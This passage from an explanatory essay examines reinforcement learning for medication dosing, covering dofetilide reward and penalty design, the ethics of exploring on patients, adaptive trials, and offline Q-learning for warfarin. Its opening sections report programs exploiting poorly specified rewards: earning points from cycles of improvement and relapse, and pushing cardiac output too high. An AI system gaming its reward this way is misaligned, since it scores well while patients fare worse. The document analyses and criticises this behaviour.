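The cap limits the points for each step but not their total. Suppose that lactate falls from 6 to 2 mmol/L in four steps of 1 and then jumps back to 6. The four falls earn about 6.1 points and the jump loses only 2.0, so the program gains 4.1 points although the patient is no better. Without the cap, the falls and the jump would cancel out. Four such cycles would earn more than survival does. Real patients are unlikely to follow this pattern exactly, but the reward favours slow improvements followed by sudden relapses over a steady level.

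### Higher scores with worse results

Adiyeke and colleagues found a conflict between measurements and outcomes in the records of 50,021 operations. Low blood pressure during surgery can deprive the kidneys of blood, so the team wanted a program that would prevent both low pressure and kidney injury. Besides the reward in the table, they tried one that put more weight on stable pressure. It gave +3 for a normal reading and −3 for an abnormal reading or a sudden change, and applied the 15 points for the kidneys only at the end. Higher scores under this version were associated with *more* kidney injury, and the team dropped it.

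Rough arithmetic suggests why. The average operation in the test data lasted about 16 intervals of 15 minutes. A patient with normal pressure throughout would earn 48 points, or 33 after losing 15 for kidney injury. A patient with normal pressure half the time and no kidney injury would end up with only 15. Yet low pressure was only weakly associated with kidney injury in these patients. In the training data, which made up the larger part of the data, 12% of those with low pressure had the injury, compared with 10% of the others.

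Pallarès López saw a similar problem in simulated patients. The program could adjust the volume of circulating blood, the heart rate and the strength of contraction, and its reward rose from 0 to 1 as the heart's output went from 3.8 to 5.2 litres a minute. Above that the reward stayed at 1, with no penalty for going higher, and the program drove the output to about 6.5 litres and the average blood pressure to 110 mmHg, which is too high. A penalty for the heart's power output brought the flow down to about 5.6 litres, but the program then kept raising and lowering the blood volume because there was no penalty for making changes. Adding a penalty of 0.2 for each quantity changed stopped that. Both faults became visible only after training, and they harmed nobody because the patients were simulated.

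### How many successes is one torsades worth?

The best second dose for the invented 68-year-old depended on the penalty for torsades. A simpler example, with made-up probabilities, shows what that penalty means. A doctor can start a patient on a high or low dose of an antiarrhythmic. The reward is +1 if the patient goes home on the drug in normal rhythm, 0 if the doctor stops the drug, and −P for torsades.

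| | Success (+1) | Drug stopped (0) | Torsades (−P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| Low dose | 65% | 34.8% | 0.2% |

The expected rewards are:

- High dose: 0.75 − 0.01P
- Low dose: 0.65 − 0.002P

The two doses score equally when 0.10 = 0.008P, so P = 12.5. The high dose scores higher when P is 5 (0.70 versus 0.64), and the low dose scores higher when P is 50 (0.55 versus 0.25).

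In 1,000 patients, the high dose would produce 100 more successes and 8 more cases of torsades, or 12.5 extra successes for each extra case. P is the number of successes that one case of torsades cancels out, so the preferred dose changes when P passes 12.5. Trials can be used to estimate this threshold, but whether P should be above or below it is a value judgement.

A designer who sets the penalty P at 1,000 to be safe will get a program that treats nobody. Not giving the drug scores 0, while the high dose scores less than 0 once P passes 75, and the low dose does too once P passes 325. In the dofetilide study, the penalty of −10 involves no trade-off because it is the only nonzero reward. Changing it to −1,000 would multiply every Q-value by 100 and leave every preference unchanged.

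The flip point is also only as accurate as the estimates of risk. If the true difference in torsades between the two doses were 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.8, the flip would move from 12.5 to 25. Trials of a rare harm can easily be wrong by that much. At P = 12.5 the two doses score the same, but one carries five times the risk of torsades, so a cautious patient may not see them as equal. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling* makes the general objection that the largest expected total reward may not be the right goal where safety is critical.

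De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025) had to revise a penalty for this reason in *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*. They were dosing givinostat, a drug for a blood cancer in which the bone marrow makes too many cells. Too low a dose leaves the disease uncontrolled, and too high a dose makes platelets or white cells dangerously scarce. Their first reward gave up to 66 points for good blood counts in simulated patients and 0 for severe toxicity. The program learned to give low doses, which rarely caused toxicity but controlled the disease in too few patients.

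They then softened the penalty. The new policy started patients on 150 or 200 mg a day, while the protocol for a planned trial starts them on 100 mg. The policy brought all three blood counts under control in 77% of simulated patients, compared with 83% under the protocol, and 40% had at least one severe toxicity, compared with 14% under the protocol. Since the protocol did better on both measures, no value of P would make the learned policy preferable.

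De Carlo and colleagues also trained a separate program for each simulated patient, using the original harsh reward. With doses fitted to the individual, 93% of patients responded and none had severe toxicity, so the conflict between benefit and harm largely disappeared. But each program was trained on the same patient it later treated, which is not possible with real patients.

### Who should set the penalty

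In most studies, the people who build the program choose the values of the rewards and penalties. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* calls current running scores mostly ad hoc and says researchers typically don't check whether maximising them is a reasonable clinical goal. *medDreamer* (2025), by contrast, describes its reward for survival as a constant that clinicians set.

Another approach is to infer the values from what doctors do. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, worked backwards from treatment records to the reward the clinicians seemed to have in mind. This is appealing because medical records rarely state a goal, but it assumes that the recorded treatment was close to the best available. If doctors lowered doses out of habit, the inferred reward could penalize side effects more heavily than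 the doctors intended.

The same kind of inference works, roughly, on the dofetilide label. In its two placebo-controlled trials, 500 micrograms kept 12 and 15 more patients in every 100 in normal rhythm at six months than 250 micrograms did. Torsades was about 0.6 percentage points more common on doses above 250 and up to 500 than on 250. Dividing the added benefit by the added risk gives a P of about 20 to 25, above which 250 becomes the better dose. The label directs patients whose kidneys work well to start on 500, which makes sense only if one case of torsades counts for less than about 20 to 25 patients in normal rhythm. The label therefore implies a limit on P, whether or not the people who wrote it thought of it that way. The estimate is crude because it rests on seven cases of torsades and combines different groups of patients.

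There is a good case for asking patients how much risk they would accept, since the person who may regain a normal rhythm is also the one who may suffer torsades. A patient whom fibrillation leaves breathless on the stairs may accept a risk that one with mild palpitations would refuse, so one fixed penalty can't suit both. Programmers can calculate the penalty at which the recommended dose changes, and doctors can explain what torsades involves, but neither group has special authority on how much relief is worth that risk. Regulators and hospitals would still need to set outer limits, since a patient's consent doesn't make every dose acceptable.

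### Pain relief and survival in intensive care

Leaving an outcome out of the reward sets its price at zero. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, tested what happens when that outcome is death. Earlier programs for sedation had worked towards less pain or steadier vital signs, and none had included survival as a goal. The January 2026 study used records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to train two policies, which recommended hourly doses of opioids, benzodiazepines and two other sedatives, propofol and dexmedetomidine. Over a whole stay, the reward adds up to

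−w_pain × (average pain ÷ maximum pain) − w_death × (1 if the patient died by 30 days after discharge, otherwise 0)

For the pain-only policy, w_death was zero. For the joint policy it was ten times w_pain, so one death counted as much as ten stays in the worst possible pain. Under that weighting, sparing a patient one such stay would justify raising the risk of death by ten percentage points. The discount factor of 0.99 an hour weakens the penalty further. From the first hour of a ten-day stay, a death at the end counts only about 2.4 times as much as constant maximum pain throughout.

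On average, both policies recommended doses close to the doctors', but they differed for patients with many other illnesses. As the burden of illness rose, the pain-only policy recommended more opioid and less propofol than the doctors had given, while the joint policy recommended less opioid and more sustained propofol. Neither policy had access to diagnoses, so other measurements must have reflected the burden of illness.

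Romero-Hernández and Camara then scored how closely the doctors' actual doses matched each policy in stays excluded from training. Closer agreement with either policy correlated with less pain. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy also correlated with slightly higher mortality (0.119), while closer agreement with the joint policy correlated with lower mortality (−0.316).

These correlations don't establish that the pain-only policy would kill patients or that the joint policy would save them. Doctors often give high doses of opioids to people who are dying, so high doses can accompany both low pain and death in the records. A program would learn to copy those doses if rewarded only for reducing pain, and to avoid them under the joint reward, even if the opioids had caused none of the deaths. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge this kind of confounding and call their findings preliminary.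 The difference in doses is more certain, and an average across all patients would have hidden it.

### Lightheadedness in pacemaker patients

Patients can rate their pain on a numerical scale, but many clinical goals have no such measure. In *Strategies and Considerations for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Komp, Boggaram and colleagues (2025) discuss programs that would adjust a pacemaker's settings while the patient goes about daily life. They use *reward translation* to mean turning a clinical aim into a number that the device can calculate from its own data.

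Their example is a patient who feels lightheaded during exercise. A doctor would understand the complaint, but for the device it could mean that it paced the atria too slowly, that the ventricles failed to reach the intended rate, or that the heart rate dropped suddenly at the pacemaker's upper limit. Each explanation leads to a different reward.

Even when a device correctly infers lightheadedness from its data, penalizing that symptom can cause another. The device may learn to pace faster, and pacing too fast may give the patient chest pain, which the reward doesn't penalize. The designers could add a penalty for chest pain, but they would first need a way to infer that symptom from the data too. Komp and colleagues conclude that the reward needs constant evaluation and refinement.

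### Keeping the objectives separate

One answer to these problems is to keep separate Q-values for success and torsades, instead of adding them together, and show the doctor both. In the invented example, the doctor would see a 75% chance of success and a 1% chance of torsades for the high dose, and 65% and 0.2% for the low dose, and could discuss them with the patient before anyone chose P. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a recent review, supports showing more than one outcome, arguing that a model can't give useful guidance if it predicts the return of fibrillation without considering toxicity or other treatments.

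The arithmetic is easy as long as the later decisions are fixed, for example if doctors carry on as they do now. For any action,

Q(total) = Q(success) − P × Q(torsades)

where Q(torsades) is the expected number of cases. Researchers can estimate the two parts once, and anyone can apply their own P afterwards.

The problem gets harder when the program has to find the best policy itself. The value of giving 500 micrograms at the second dose depends on what the program will do at the third, and the program can't choose the best third dose without a value for P. The designers must either train a policy for each of many values of P or have the program keep a collection of policies. They can discard any policy that another one beats on every goal, as the trial protocol beat the softened givinostat policy. The number left tends to grow with each added goal, such as fewer bleeds or a shorter stay.

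Separate values also show how little is known about rare harms. If a Q-value for torsades rested on three cases, doctors could see how weak the estimate was, whereas a weighted sum would hide that weakness in a single number. This is better for the patient but makes the program harder to use, because doctors would have to weigh several uncertain numbers at each dose, sometimes at night. A hospital could avoid this by setting a maximum risk of torsades and having the program seek the most successes below it, but someone would still have to choose the maximum.

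## Why trial and error on patients is unsafe

No matter who sets the penalty or the maximum risk for torsades, the program still has to estimate how often each dose causes it. An online program does this by giving patients the doses, including some it currently rates as worse than others.

### Random doses by design

The simplest rule for exploration is *epsilon-greedy*. The program picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value.

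With ε = 0.1, each dosing decision has a 10% chance of being random. Dofetilide loading takes six doses, so about 47% of patients would get at least one random decision (1 − 0.9⁶). Over the 2,037 doses in Levy and colleagues' records, about 204 decisions would be random, more than the 144 dose reductions the doctors made.

With two actions, half of the random picks would match the action the program rates highest. The other half would depart from it, on about 102 doses, affecting 26% of patients (1 − 0.95⁶). Many of these departures would do little harm, but some would come when the QTc is already long. In Rast and colleagues' hospital series, the QTc passed 500 ms in 25.6% of patients. Suppose a program can only continue or stop the drug, and has learned to stop it every time the QTc passes 500 ms. Random choice would still continue the drug in 5% of those patients, or about 13 of every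 1,000 who start it.

Designers can't just leave out the random choices, because a *greedy* program, which always takes the best-rated action, can settle on the wrong one for good. The clearest example is a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which each patient gets a single decision. Suppose a high dose succeeds in 75% of patients and a low dose in 65%. The program tries each dose on one patient, then always gives the one with the better average. If the high dose fails in its first patient and the low dose succeeds, the high dose's average is 0 and the low dose's average will always stay above 0, so the program never tries the high dose again. The chance of this is 0.25 × 0.65, or about 16%. The chance of getting stuck this way is one in four in an example from *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), and at least 1% in an easier case in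 *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021).

Testing each dose on more patients at the start doesn't remove the problem. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), earlier researchers proved that greedy learning can still fail with substantial probability after many initial samples. The program updates its estimate only for the dose it gives, so a dose that did badly by chance in the first tests keeps its bad average if the program stops giving it.

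*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that greedy learning succeeds when the results of an inferior option are enough to show that it is inferior. This condition might hold for the QTc, which rises linearly with the blood level of dofetilide, so results on 250 micrograms help to predict results on 500. But the label's trials had only 11 cases of torsades across all doses, too few to estimate with any confidence how the risk changes with dose.

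### How long rare harms take to show

If a dose causes torsades with probability *p*, the chance that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a risk if it would have produced so clean a record less than 5% of the time. For a risk of 1%:

0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298

Seeing no cases in about 300 patients therefore rules out a risk above 1%, but not a smaller one. The 3/*n* rule works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small risks, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) recommends the rule for harms that have not appeared in a drug's trials, but warns that a study may miss a real harm because it was too small or too short, or left out the patients most at risk. At the dofetilide label's rate of 0.8%, there is a 9% chance that none of 300 patients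 would have torsades.

The program needs this evidence for each action in each state. At ε = 0.1 with two actions, it chooses the lower-rated action 5% of the time, so it needs 6,000 decisions in a state to try that action 300 times. Eight equally common states would need 48,000 doses, or about 8,300 patients. Even 300 tries without an event would only rule out a risk above 1% *per dose*. Over six doses, that risk adds up to 5.9%, about seven times the label's rate for the whole course.

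Comparing two doses takes more patients still. Suppose that one causes torsades in 1% of patients and the other in 2%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To meet both conditions, the true difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance (2.8 is 1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the detection). With *n* patients in each group, the squared standard error is (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ *n*, so

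n = 2.8² × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The two groups together would have about 69 cases of torsades. At the rates in the Cleveland Clinic series, about 40 of those patients would have a cardiac arrest and about four would die.

An epsilon-greedy program might expose many more patients to the worse dose. Suppose it starts out preferring the 2% dose and gives the safer one to only 5% of patients. The comparison is then limited by the small number of patients on the safer dose. The second row below shows the same calculation with 19 patients on the 2% dose for every patient on the safer one.

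| Allocation | Patients on the 1% dose | Patients on the 2% dose | Extra cases from the worse dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 2,300 | 2,300 | 23 |
| 5% exploration, worse dose preferred | 860 | 16,300 | 163 |

The program could switch doses as soon as another dose's estimate was higher, without waiting for statistical significance, but it would then often be reacting to chance. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a penalty of 20, a single case of torsades lowers a Q-value by about 1, which equals the reward for a complete success. That could be enough to make the program abandon a good dose. A bad dose can also look safe by chance, since a dose with a 2% risk of torsades has a 36% chance of causing none in its first 50 patients.

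### How dosing differs from a game

Trial and error is safe in Go because a program that loses can start a new game, but a program that learns this way on patients can kill them. Later successes can offset a death in the program's total score, but they don't help the patient who died. Komp and colleagues point out that a pacemaker program free to search every setting might try 200 beats a minute, or 10. A shield, which blocks actions known to be unsafe, can exclude settings as obviously wrong as these, but some harmful choices look reasonable when the program makes them.

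Delayed effects make such choices harder to recognise. Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, describe how a program learning by trial and error may give too much insulin in pursuit of a quick improvement in blood glucose, which then falls dangerously low. Dofetilide builds up over about three days, so a dose that looks harmless after three hours may cause harm on the second day. A program learning Go also gets its result late, but it can finish one game before it starts the next. A hospital that starts five patients a day on dofetilide will have started ten more before it sees a harm that takes two days to appear.

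Patients also differ from one another, whereas the rules of Go are the same in every game. Komp and colleagues discuss two trials of faster pacing in people whose hearts contract normally but fill poorly. Patients in one trial reported a better quality of life, but in the other, faster pacing during exercise improved neither oxygen consumption nor the heart's output. One possible explanation is that some of these patients do better at higher heart rates and others at lower ones. If so, a program would have to explore separately in each group, because learning from the average would suit neither.

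The burden of that exploration may fall unevenly across groups of patients. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) measures a group's share of the burden by how far its treatment fell short of the best it could have had in hindsight, and argues that an ordinary learning rule does not guarantee a fair split. It also takes longer to learn which doses work for a small group. If one patient in ten has failing kidneys, a hospital must treat about 3,000 people to see 300 with that condition.

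Finally, an online program changes while doctors are using it. Treating 300 patients without harm is evidence that a dosing rule is safe only if all 300 were dosed by the same rule. If the program updates its Q-values after every dose, the last patient is treated under a different rule from the first, and nobody has tested the rule that the next patient will get. Freezing the program would allow doctors to test a single rule, but the program would stop learning.

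### Consent and equipoise

Medical ethics allows doctors to experiment on patients under certain conditions. The best known is *equipoise*, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Sim (2019) describes two versions in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*. Charles Fried's original version requires the individual investigator to have no preference between the treatments. Benjamin Freedman later required only that the expert community as a whole be undecided, so a doctor with a personal preference can still take part. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) adds a second condition, that the trial's design should resolve the uncertainty.

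Epsilon-greedy exploration is hard to justify under Fried's version of equipoise, which requires the individual investigator to have no preference between the treatments. Whenever the program's random choice differs from the dose with the highest Q-value, the patient gets a dose that the program rates as worse. If those Q-values count as the investigator's opinion, there is no equipoise.

On Freedman's version, whether a dose can be chosen at random depends on the decision. At a QTc of 485 ms after the first dose of dofetilide, the label allows a patient to stay on 500 micrograms, but a careful doctor might prefer 250, so choosing between them at random could be acceptable. If the QTc is 510 ms after the third dose, giving another would be unacceptable, because the label requires stopping the drug and there is no uncertainty to resolve. An epsilon-greedy program doesn't distinguish between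 these cases. With a fixed ε, it also keeps giving random doses long after it has enough data to settle which dose is better.

Exploration also creates a deeper conflict between the interests of the current patient and those of future patients. Sim calls concern for the current patient individual ethics and concern for future patients collective ethics. A doctor who puts the current patient first should give the dose that looks best, but exploring means giving a dose that looks worse for this patient to gain knowledge that may help others. *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* states that in trials generally, a possible benefit to participants can't justify the risks they run, because the trial is testing whether that benefit exists. The risks have to be justified by benefits to future patients.

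Sim argues that trials that shift patients towards the better-performing treatment only partly reduce this conflict. The earliest participants gain little, because there are few results to act on. Some later participants still get a treatment that increasingly looks worse. Patients might prefer to join late, but some have to join early, and the sickest often cannot wait.

Patients can agree to take such risks for others if they understand the risks. Before joining an exploring program, they would need to know that chance may decide some of their doses, that the program may rate those doses as worse than the alternatives, and that the odds of receiving each dose change as results come in. Sim doubts that many people would understand this explanation. Participants in ordinary trials already tend to believe that doctors have chosen the treatment for their individual needs, an error called the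 therapeutic misconception. Advertising a program as personalised dosing would encourage the same belief, and consent to "AI-assisted dosing" would not cover random doses.

### The case for exploring

Randomised trials also assign treatment by chance, and in the usual design half the participants get the worse treatment, if one is worse. A program that departs from its best estimate 5% of the time seems to experiment less than that. Sim quotes the statistician Christopher Palmer's view that odds of nine to one in favour of the treatment that looks better are "a better deal for participants" than even odds.

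Doctors also vary their dosing already, without learning much from it. Levy and colleagues found a range of approaches to dofetilide despite the recommended procedure, so a patient's dose may depend partly on who is on duty. This variation is hard to learn from because of confounding. An exploring program would at least make its random decisions with known probabilities, so those decisions would be free of this confounding. *Clinical research and medical care* argues that regulators demand excessively detailed consent forms even for trials that compare widely accepted treatments, which makes it harder to learn from routine care.

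Refusing to explore also harms patients, though they are harder to identify. Investigators began setting dofetilide doses by kidney function only partway through the drug's trials, and torsades became rarer afterwards. Today's procedure may have faults that researchers can't detect from old records, such as lowering the dose too late. If a better rule exists, every patient treated under the current one receives worse care than they could.

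These are good reasons to experiment, but they don't justify unsupervised exploration. A trial admits only patients for whom either treatment is acceptable, and an ethics committee reviews the plan before anyone joins. The investigators fix the question and the number of participants in advance and compare groups treated over the same period. They can plan interim analyses and stop early if one group is doing clearly worse. Other hospitals can use the result. An epsilon-greedy program also chooses some treatments at random, but it lacks the other features of a trial, and a hospital that added them would be running a trial.

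### Trials that adjust the odds

Some trials use the results so far to decide how to assign the next patients. The idea dates from 1933, when William Thompson proposed giving more patients the treatment that looks better so far. In *Thompson sampling*, the chance of receiving a treatment equals the current probability that it is the best. If the results give a 70% probability that dose A beats dose B, the next patient has a 70% chance of getting A. Exploration decreases as the answer becomes clear, unlike in epsilon-greedy exploration with a fixed ε.

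*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reviews the troubled history of adaptive trials. In 1985, investigators tested ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on newborn babies with failing lungs. Each result changed later babies' odds of being assigned to each treatment. The one baby given conventional treatment died, and the 11 given ECMO survived. With only one baby in the comparison group, the result was open to dispute, and the imbalance helped prompt a second trial with fixed odds.

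Adjusting the odds can also put more patients on the worse treatment. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations by Thall and colleagues of two-treatment trials with up to 200 patients. In the worst case simulated, Thompson sampling had a 43% chance of putting over 20 more patients on the inferior treatment than on the better one. Robertson and colleagues caution that this result may not hold for other adaptive methods. Investigators can reduce the risk by starting with equal odds and limiting how far the odds may move.

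Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, use both precautions and build risk into the choice of dose:

1. The first participants (24 or 40 in the settings the team recommends) get a dose at random, with equal odds.
2. The program fits two statistical models to the results, one for benefit and one for safety. Both take account of each participant's characteristics.
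3. For a new participant, it draws many plausible values from both models and scores every dose as *w* × benefit + (1 − *w*) × safety.
4. A dose's odds are the share of draws in which it scores highest, subject to a minimum of 5% or 10%.
5. The program picks a dose using those odds and updates both models when the result arrives.

Investigators choose *w*, the weight on benefit, before the trial. Kanrar and colleagues suggest a high value for cancer, where patients may accept more toxicity, and a low value for skin disease.

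Simulations of 1,000 trials, each with 200 participants, compared risk-aware Thompson sampling with a benefit-only version and with assigning doses at equal odds. The benefit-only version was less safe than equal odds because it gave many participants the highest dose, which was the most effective but the least safe. The risk-aware version was the safest of the three but provided somewhat less benefit than the benefit-only version.

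The team also replayed a real trial of a drug for alopecia areata, a disease that causes hair loss, with 654 participants, five doses and a placebo. The benefit-only version favoured the highest dose, while the risk-aware version leaned towards the third and fourth doses. Regulators later approved the third. When the program chose a dose that a participant had not received, the team had to use a predicted result, so the replay is weaker evidence than a new trial would be. Assigning doses with equal odds remained the best way to identify the most effective one.

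The minimum probability of assignment to each group ensures that some exploration continues. With six groups and a minimum of 5%, at least a quarter of participants get something other than the favoured treatment, however poor the alternatives look. A lower minimum would put fewer participants in those other groups, but it would make the estimates less reliable.

The method would need changes before anyone could use it for dofetilide. It assigns each participant one treatment, whereas loading involves up to six decisions. Its safety model also requires a continuous measurement, which was a white-cell count in the alopecia trial. The QTc would fit, but torsades is a yes-or-no outcome, and Kanrar and colleagues leave such outcomes to later work. Even with a suitable model, if torsades occurred at the rate given on the drug's label, a trial of 200 patients would produce only one or two cases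 to learn from.

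## Learning from past records: warfarin, heparin and diuretics

Clinics and drug trials have recorded huge numbers of dosing decisions, and a program can learn from them without giving anyone a random dose. Researchers working on warfarin, heparin and diuretics have mostly used such records. The dofetilide study also used them, but its algorithm, SARSA, estimates how well the doctors' practice turns out. Later researchers wanted a policy better than the doctors', so they used *Q-learning*, which estimates how well treatment would go if the program made the best choice at every later step.

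### How Q-learning works offline

Q-learning goes through the records dose by dose and updates its Q-values as SARSA does, with one difference. Where SARSA uses the value of the doctor's actual next action, Q-learning uses the highest Q-value of any action a′ available in the next state S′, whatever the doctor did:

Q_new(S, A) = Q_old(S, A) + α × [R + γ × max Q(S′, a′) − Q_old(S, A)]

Suppose one doctor chooses good starting doses but reacts too slowly to the next blood test, while another chooses poor starting doses but reacts well. SARSA assigns a lower value to the first doctor's starting doses because of the slow reactions that followed. Q-learning can combine the first doctor's starting doses with the second doctor's reactions, even if no patient in the records received both.

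Taking the maximum is also the method's main weakness, because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. In an invented example, the program chooses among seven dose changes for a patient on warfarin with a low INR. Each change would in truth give an average of 10 days in range over the next two weeks, with a standard deviation of 4 days between patients. Doctors have made six of the changes so often that the recorded averages are almost exactly 10 days. They have made the seventh, a very large increase, in only four such patients, so its average has a standard error of 4 ÷ √4, or 2 days.

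Half the time, the average for the large increase comes out above 10, typically by about 1.6 days, and becomes the maximum; otherwise the maximum stays at 10. Because only overestimates affect the maximum, the value of the best action is too high by about 0.8 days on average. The update carries this excess back to the previous visit, where taking another maximum adds more. Over ten such visits, with γ at 0.99 per visit, the excess grows to almost 8 days, and there are no new patients whose results could correct it.

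Doses that no doctor gave are a worse problem. A table leaves them at their starting value, which is why untried reductions ranked above "keep" in the dofetilide study. Many researchers now use a neural network instead of a table. The network calculates a value for every dose in every state by extending patterns in the records, but the records contain no outcomes for untried doses to check those values against. Researchers call the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*.

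*Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* reports that an anaesthetic policy learned offline without any constraint had a slightly higher estimated return than the constrained version, but violated hard safety limits at a rate of 4.2%. Choosing by estimated return alone would therefore have meant picking the more dangerous policy.

### Two ways to stay near the records

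*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ), which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced, removes rare actions before taking the maximum. In its version for a fixed list of actions, a second model, G, learns from the records how often doctors choose each action in each state. The program may consider action a in state s only if

G(a | s) ÷ max G(a′ | s) ≥ τ

so an action has to be at least τ times as common as the most common one. The policy is then the allowed action with the highest Q-value, and the update takes its maximum over the same restricted list.

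Suppose that, for one kind of patient, doctors keep the warfarin dose the same 60% of the time, raise it by up to 10% in 25% of cases, by 10 to 20% in 12%, and by more than 20% in 3%. Dividing each share by the largest gives ratios of 1, 0.42, 0.20 and 0.05. With τ at 0.3, the program can only keep the dose or raise it by up to 10%. With τ at 0.1, it can also raise the dose by 10 to 20%. At τ = 0 the method becomes ordinary Q-learning, and at τ = 1 it copies whatever doctors do most often. Insulin doses lie on a continuous scale, so Deng and colleagues used a network to generate doses like those in the records for the program to choose from.

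*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) keeps every action on the list but lowers the values of those that the records don't support. It trains the network to minimise, on average over the records,

[Q(S, A) − target]² + λ × [log Σ exp Q(S, a) − Q(S, A)]

The first part is the usual error, with the target R + γ × max Q(S′, a′). The second part is a penalty. Its sum covers all actions, and the logarithm of that sum is close to the highest Q-value in the state. The penalty is therefore large when some action has a much higher Q-value than the action the doctor chose. The designer sets the penalty's weight, λ.

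For example, a state might have two actions. Doctors always kept the dose, which has a value of 2, and the network has extrapolated a value of 5 for a large increase. The bracket is log(e² + e⁵) − 2, or 3.05. If the value of the increase falls to 1, the bracket shrinks to 0.31. Training lowers this value because there are no records of a large increase to push it back up. Lowering the value of a dose with many good results in the file, by contrast, would make the first part of the formula larger.

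*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* used CQL rather than BCQ for insulin because CQL penalises doses poorly supported by the data while still allowing some generalisation. In the anaesthetic study, the CQL penalty removed most violations of the safety limits.

Both methods can prevent the program from recommending a better dose than doctors usually give. If the 3% of doctors who raise warfarin by more than 20% are getting better results than everyone else, BCQ at τ = 0.1 still can't recommend an increase that large. A common dose also isn't necessarily safe. τ and λ determine how far the program may move from current practice, so their values can matter as much as the data.

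### Warfarin in four large trials

Petch and colleagues applied BCQ to warfarin, using records from four trials that had compared the drug with newer anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation. They developed the program on 22,502 patients from three of the trials and tested it on 5,730 from the fourth, RE-LY. Together, the records contained 892,333 pairs of a dose and the INR that followed. Trial records suit this work better than most hospital files because investigators collect them according to a fixed plan and monitors check them.

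The state in the main model consisted of current and earlier INRs and warfarin doses. The program had seven actions: to keep the dose the same, or to raise or lower it by up to 10%, by 10 to 20%, or by more than 20%. The model covers only titration, not a patient's first doses. Petch and colleagues also used double Q-learning, in which one network picks the best next action and another estimates its value. Because the two networks make somewhat different errors, this reduces the overestimation that comes from taking the highest estimated value, but it adds no information about doses that were rarely given.

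Warfarin patients may come back after five days or after forty, and an ordinary Markov decision process would count either gap as one step. The team therefore used a *semi-Markov* process, in which a decision lasts until the next visit. For a gap of k days, the target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ × max Q(S′, a′)

where each r is 1 if the INR was in range that day and 0 otherwise. Patients don't have daily tests, so the team drew a straight line between one INR and the next.

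Suppose a patient's INR is 1.6, the doctor raises the dose, and ten days later the INR is 2.6. On a straight line between the two readings, the INR rises by 0.1 a day and reaches 2.0 on day four, so the decision receives seven days of reward. With a daily γ of 0.99, chosen here for illustration, the discounted reward for those days totals 6.6, and the value of the next visit is discounted to 90%.

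The straight line can also reward a bad decision. If the INR goes from 1.5 at one visit to 4.0 at the next, the line is within the target range for 40% of the interval. The program collects reward for those days even though the patient was at risk of a clot at the first test and of a bleed at the second.

The team compared the learned policy with the doctors and with a published set of rules:

| INR | Doctors | Rules | Learned policy |
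|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Kept the dose in 32% of cases, raised it by more than 20% in 36% | Raise by 15% | Change of more than 20% in 63% of cases |
| Above 3.5 | Kept the dose in 25%, cut it by more than 20% in 28% | Cut by 10 to 15%, after a pause if the INR is 4 or more | Change of more than 20% in 20% of cases |

The rules also raise the dose by 10% at an INR of 1.5 to 1.99 and leave it unchanged from 2.0 to 3.0. The learned policy adjusted doses more aggressively than the rules and rarely left the dose unchanged when the INR was out of range. Very high INRs call for particular caution because there may be few examples to learn from. *Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing* found that a learned warfarin rule could fail to give sensible doses at these levels even in simulated patients.

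### What a comparison between clinics can show

No clinic in RE-LY used the policy to set warfarin doses, so Petch and colleagues tested it by comparing the trial's 903 clinics. They measured how closely each clinic's doses matched the policy's recommendations and how much time its patients spent in range. They adjusted for patients' age, weight and illnesses, the type of clinic and the country's wealth, among other things. They then did the same for the published rules.

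| For each 10% more agreement with | Change in time in range (percentage points) | Hazard ratio for stroke, other clots and major bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| The learned policy | +6.78 (6.29 to 7.28) | 0.89 (0.81 to 0.98) |
| The rules | +6.10 (5.67 to 6.54) | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.98) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. A hazard ratio of 0.89 means the events occurred at an 11% lower rate. (The abstract gives the upper limit for the learned policy as 1.00, but 0.98 fits the reported p-value of 0.015.) A neural network trained on 22,502 patients did about as well as six simple rules. A second version of the program, which also used age, ethnicity, other drugs and similar facts, did no better, at 6.49 points. The team suspects it learned patterns specific to the three development trials.

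Comparing clinics rather than individual patients reduces the confounding that arises when doctors give unusual doses to unusually ill patients, because a clinic's average mostly reflects its dosing habits.

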